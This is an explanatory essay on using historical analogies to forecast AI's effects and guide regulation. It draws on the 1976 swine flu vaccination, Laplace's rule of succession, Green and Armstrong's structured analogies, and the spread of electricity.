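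One of their examples began in early 1976, when a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. He had caught a flu virus that seemed to be related to the one behind the pandemic of 1918. The lists for that March might have looked like this:

| List | Entry |
|---|---|
| Known | The virus has infected more than 200 soldiers at the base and killed one. |
| Unclear | Can it spread outside the base? |
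| Presumed | A virus related to that of 1918 will be as deadly. |
| Likeness to 1918 | The two viruses seem to be related. |
| Differences from 1918 | Doctors have flu vaccines and antibiotics, and no outbreak has appeared outside the base. |

President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine seems to have caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people.

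Russell Alexander, a public health professor who sat on the government's advisory committee, had asked his colleagues what new evidence would change their minds about vaccinating everybody. Neustadt and May recommended asking "Alexander's question" about every important presumption. In 1976 it could have drawn attention to the alternative of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread.

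If the virus had spread, Ford would have looked wise. Making lists doesn't settle how much risk a government should accept, but it makes it harder to forget which parts of an argument are guesses. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials who make such lists decide better. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) looked for evidence on whether analogies of any kind improve forecasts and found very little.

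### What connects the likeness to the conclusion?

Someone can fill a page with likenesses and still have no argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two conditions that the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed for a good analogy:

- In the source, there must be a clear connection between the features it shares with the target and the further feature that someone wants to infer.
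- There must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. The analogy fails if the target is known to lack something that the connection depends on.

Geometry provides a clean example. Among all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume among all boxes with the same surface area? Counting the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles won't help, but the proof for rectangles does. The two sides of a rectangle, *a* and *b*, have a fixed sum, and the area is their product. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A box with edges *x*, *y* and *z* has three different faces, with areas *xy*, *yz* and *zx*. These areas also have a fixed sum, half the surface area, and their product is the square of the volume:

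(xy)(yz)(zx) = (xyz)²

So the same reason applies, and the cube has the largest volume.

Additional similarities can weaken an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Because cold makes life harder, the comparison better supports life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica.

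The argument that AI will create new jobs because earlier machines did may fail Bartha's second condition, since AI can often do the new jobs itself, unlike those machines. If so, there must be another reason to expect plenty of new jobs.

Bartha's first condition allows connections other than a known cause, such as a strong correlation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and ability to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted electricity, so he suspected they would attract lightning too. The philosopher Mary Hesse thought a good analogy needed a causal connection, which Franklin didn't have. Bartha's condition is less strict, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a connection is good enough.

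The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on facts about its subject. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal scheme. Bartha's conditions therefore work best as questions that a critic asks an advocate.

How much the advocate is trying to prove also matters. Franklin concluded only "Let the experiment be made." An analogy can justify paying for research or monitoring if it shows that a possibility deserves attention. A law based on a forecast needs an analogy that shows the forecast is likely to be right, which is much harder to find.

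### What can three cases show?

Some arguments from history rely mainly on technology's good record. The title of Schlott's (2026) commentary, published by the libertarian Cato Institute on 13 November, begins *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* and continues "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* makes a similar argument. Its writer told an MIT professor that the mass adoption of technology had so far always turned out well for humanity.

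The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a few cases. If something has happened in *k* out of *n* similar cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This assumes that every possible rate of success was equally likely before the first case. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three successes do not make a fourth certain.

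Suppose the three cases are steam power, electricity and computers, and all three made life better. The rule then gives AI a 4/5 chance of doing the same. If we count steam as bad, because British workers gained so little from it for two generations, the chance falls to 3/5. It falls only because we changed our minds about whether later gains make up for early losses, not because we learned anything new about AI or steam.

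The choice of reference class can change the answer even more:

| Reference class | Good outcomes | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity and computers | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| The same three, with steam counted as bad | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| The same three, counted as one long process of industrialisation | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| The same three plus farming, counted as bad because it may have harmed early farmers' health | 3 of 4 | 67% |
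| Thirty kinds of household appliance | 30 of 30 | 97% |
| The arrival of a more capable species, from the point of view of the Neanderthals | 0 of 1 | 33% |

Laplace's rule doesn't help anyone choose between these rows. It also assumes that AI belongs in the chosen class. Suppose we think there is an even chance that AI belongs with steam, electricity and computers, and would otherwise have no idea how it will turn out. The 80% then becomes:

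0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

The 80% figure is an average over the possible true rates of success. After three successes in three, the probability that the true rate is below *x* is x⁴, so there is still about a 5% chance that it is below 47%.

The claim that technology has always turned out well for humanity also relies on a record that can't include the outcome that worries people most, because nobody would be here to write about a technology that had wiped humanity out. And even if Schlott were right to be 80% optimistic, a one-in-five chance that AI makes life worse would be a good reason to take precautions, just as people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

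City AM also gives a reason for the good record. People who fear an innovation tend to focus on one harm and fail to imagine how societies and markets will adapt, and big changes take longer than most people expect. This explanation is better than a count because we can check the connection it proposes. If societies cope with new technology because they have time to adapt, past success is much less reassuring about a technology that spreads quickly.

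Two days before Schlott's commentary appeared, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used a different record to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argues that the experts who dismissed AI as hype have been wrong for over a decade, while those whose predictions sounded insane have been right. He now takes the second group's warnings of catastrophe seriously.

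A good record is a sensible reason to trust forecasters, but these forecasters earned theirs mainly by predicting what AI would be able to do. Forecasts of catastrophe haven't yet been tested. Bregman's two groups also leave out people such as Demis Hassabis, who expected rapid progress and thinks it can turn out well.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong wanted a method that would stop people from choosing the first case that supports what they already believe. They called it structured analogies, and it has five steps:

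1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, a list of ways it could end.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can.
4. The experts list likenesses and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one on the list.
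5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast, using a rule chosen in advance.

In one example, an expert had to predict how a hostile bid for a telecommunications company would end. The expert recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The rule was to use the highest-rated case. The bank takeover had gone through at about the price first offered, so the forecast was that this bid would too.

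Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised each conflict and threw out answers from experts who recognised it.

| How the forecasts were made | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one case | 38% |
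| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The fixed rule seems to have helped. In the 22 forecasts where experts ignored the outcomes of their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Experience and confidence were poor guides to accuracy. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse with structured analogies than those with less experience. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports that experts using unaided judgement did little better than novices on the same eight conflicts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for low-confidence ones.

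These results are promising, but they come from only eight conflicts. The dam dispute accounts for a good part of the improvement, and without it the averages would be 39% for structured analogies and 29% for unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random. The structured group includes only people who could think of a similar case, and they may have understood the conflict better to begin with.

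The method is hard to apply to transformative AI as a whole, because nobody alive has direct experience of the Industrial Revolution or can reliably list the ways AI could turn out. It suits smaller questions better, such as how long a government will need to set up an AI inspectorate.

Green and Armstrong retell a story that shows how this can work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues were designing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member of the team about similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% had been abandoned and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team's own project took eight years.

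How people select and score the cases can still decide the answer. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to warnings about global warming, which they compared with 26 earlier alarms. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but disputed their scores for the two alarms he knew about. One concerned radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had scored the warnings about it as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saved lives, although most experts think it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States.

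A reader of Gelman's post noticed that none of the 26 warnings had been scored as accurate. Laplace's rule would then give the next warning a 1 in 28 chance of being right. If ten had counted as accurate, the chance would be 11 in 28. Gelman also objected that the harm from radon is limited, while the possible harm from climate change is much less limited. The same objection applies to comparisons between AI and past health scares.

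### Several analogies at once

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and considered no others. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker Sea Empress ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

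A second or third comparison can expose such mistakes, and the review by the Institute for Law & AI favours using several. Green and Armstrong's figures seem to support this, since experts who recalled two or more cases were right much more often than those who recalled one. But people who can recall several cases may know more to begin with. When Green and Armstrong combined all the analogies instead of using each expert's closest one, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%. So it may help to think of several cases and then choose carefully among them, rather than average them.

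Several analogies that support the same conclusion are convincing only if they could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose there are three, each with a 30% chance of being misleading. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that all three mislead us is 0.3³, or about 3%. If they share one weakness, the chance is still 30%. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all needed people to decide what to do with them. If AI agents increasingly make those decisions themselves, all three comparisons become weaker for the same reason.

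A long list of analogies also makes it easier to find one that supports a policy an official already wants. Suppose the official has five analogies, and each is independently as likely to support strict rules as light ones. The chance that at least one supports the preferred policy is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, so finding one is hardly evidence for that policy.

The best protection is to choose the cases before working out what they imply, and to publish the rejected cases with the reasons for rejecting them. Green and Armstrong suggest that experts with opposing biases should advise on the description of the problem, and such experts could choose the cases too. They should also follow each case to its end. Adam Tooze complains that people often stop the story too early.

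At a July 2025 workshop on society after AGI, Morgan MacInnes used past episodes to argue that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their citizens. Liam Patell replied with a mathematical model in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. His reply suggests testing the analogy by checking whether welfare survived better in past rivalries between two states than in those among many.

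David Duvenaud, who co-organised a post-AGI workshop, found historical parallels useful for thinking about the future, but wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses, "even implausible ones" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). Without a precise hypothesis, it is hard to tell whether an analogy is wrong.

### A full test: "AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, so regulation can wait"

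This claim combines a historical fact, a forecast and a policy. The history is sound, since American factories took decades to replace steam power. Neustadt and May's first three lists help with the rest:

| List | Entry |
|---|---|
| Known | In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. |
| Unclear | How fast will organisations change the way they work? |
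| Presumed | AI can't do serious harm until it is in widespread use. |

Electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories to get most of the benefit. The forecast that AI will also spread slowly therefore depends on organisations facing similar costs. Many hospitals and power companies do, because they have expensive equipment and strict safety rules, but a new software company has neither.

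**The differences that matter.** AI runs on computers that offices already have, and it can help to plan the reorganisation, which weakens the forecast. The policy is weaker too, because the harm from AI may not depend on how many people use it. A badly wired house endangered the people in or near it, so the harm from electricity grew roughly with the number of buildings connected. But one person who used AI to make a biological weapon could harm millions of people who had never used it. Slow adoption would not delay such an attack, though it would delay mass unemployment.

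An observation can refute the prediction that a technology will spread "slowly" only if "slowly" is defined as a number. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, on which the odds (the share that has switched divided by the share that hasn't) grow by a constant percentage each year. Electric motors went from about 5% to 80% of American factory power between 1900 and 1930, so the odds rose from 1/19 to 4. That is a 76-fold increase, or about 15.5% a year.

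We can apply the same growth to AI's share of working hours, starting from 3.5% in 2024. This assumes that AI could eventually help with nearly all work, as motors came to power nearly all machines.

| Year | AI's share of working hours at the pace of electric motors | At three times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2029 | 7% | 24% |
| 2034 | 13% | 73% |

If a repeat of the 2024 survey found in August 2029 that AI assisted with more than 20% of working hours, AI would clearly be spreading faster than electricity did. The share of working hours measures use rather than reorganisation, but so does the figure for motors, which includes those that owners attached to their old shafts. Anyone who prefers another measure should name it before the results are known.

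Another test is whether the policy follows from the analogy. Even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, regulation can wait only if the harm is further away than the time it takes to make and enforce a law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years. A government that expects serious harm in ten years may therefore have six or seven years to spare, but one that expects it in three should already have started.

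Electricity was also regulated early. In 1884 New York State ordered its largest cities to put their overhead wires underground. American insurers, engineers and others agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, when very few homes had electric light. It set standards for safe wiring because bad wiring was already causing fires.

People who want to wait also have a good example in Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which let local authorities buy out private electricity companies after 21 years. Investors complained that this left too little time to make a profit, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years. Many people blamed the Act for Britain's slow start with electricity, although cheap gas lighting may have mattered as much.

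The wiring code dealt with a danger that insurers could already see, while the 1882 Act tried to settle who would own an industry that barely existed. If AI is like electricity in this respect, governments could reasonably wait before deciding how to tax AI companies or share out their profits, but they shouldn't wait to require tests for dangers that developers can already measure. Two laws are a very small sample, so this comparison needs testing too.
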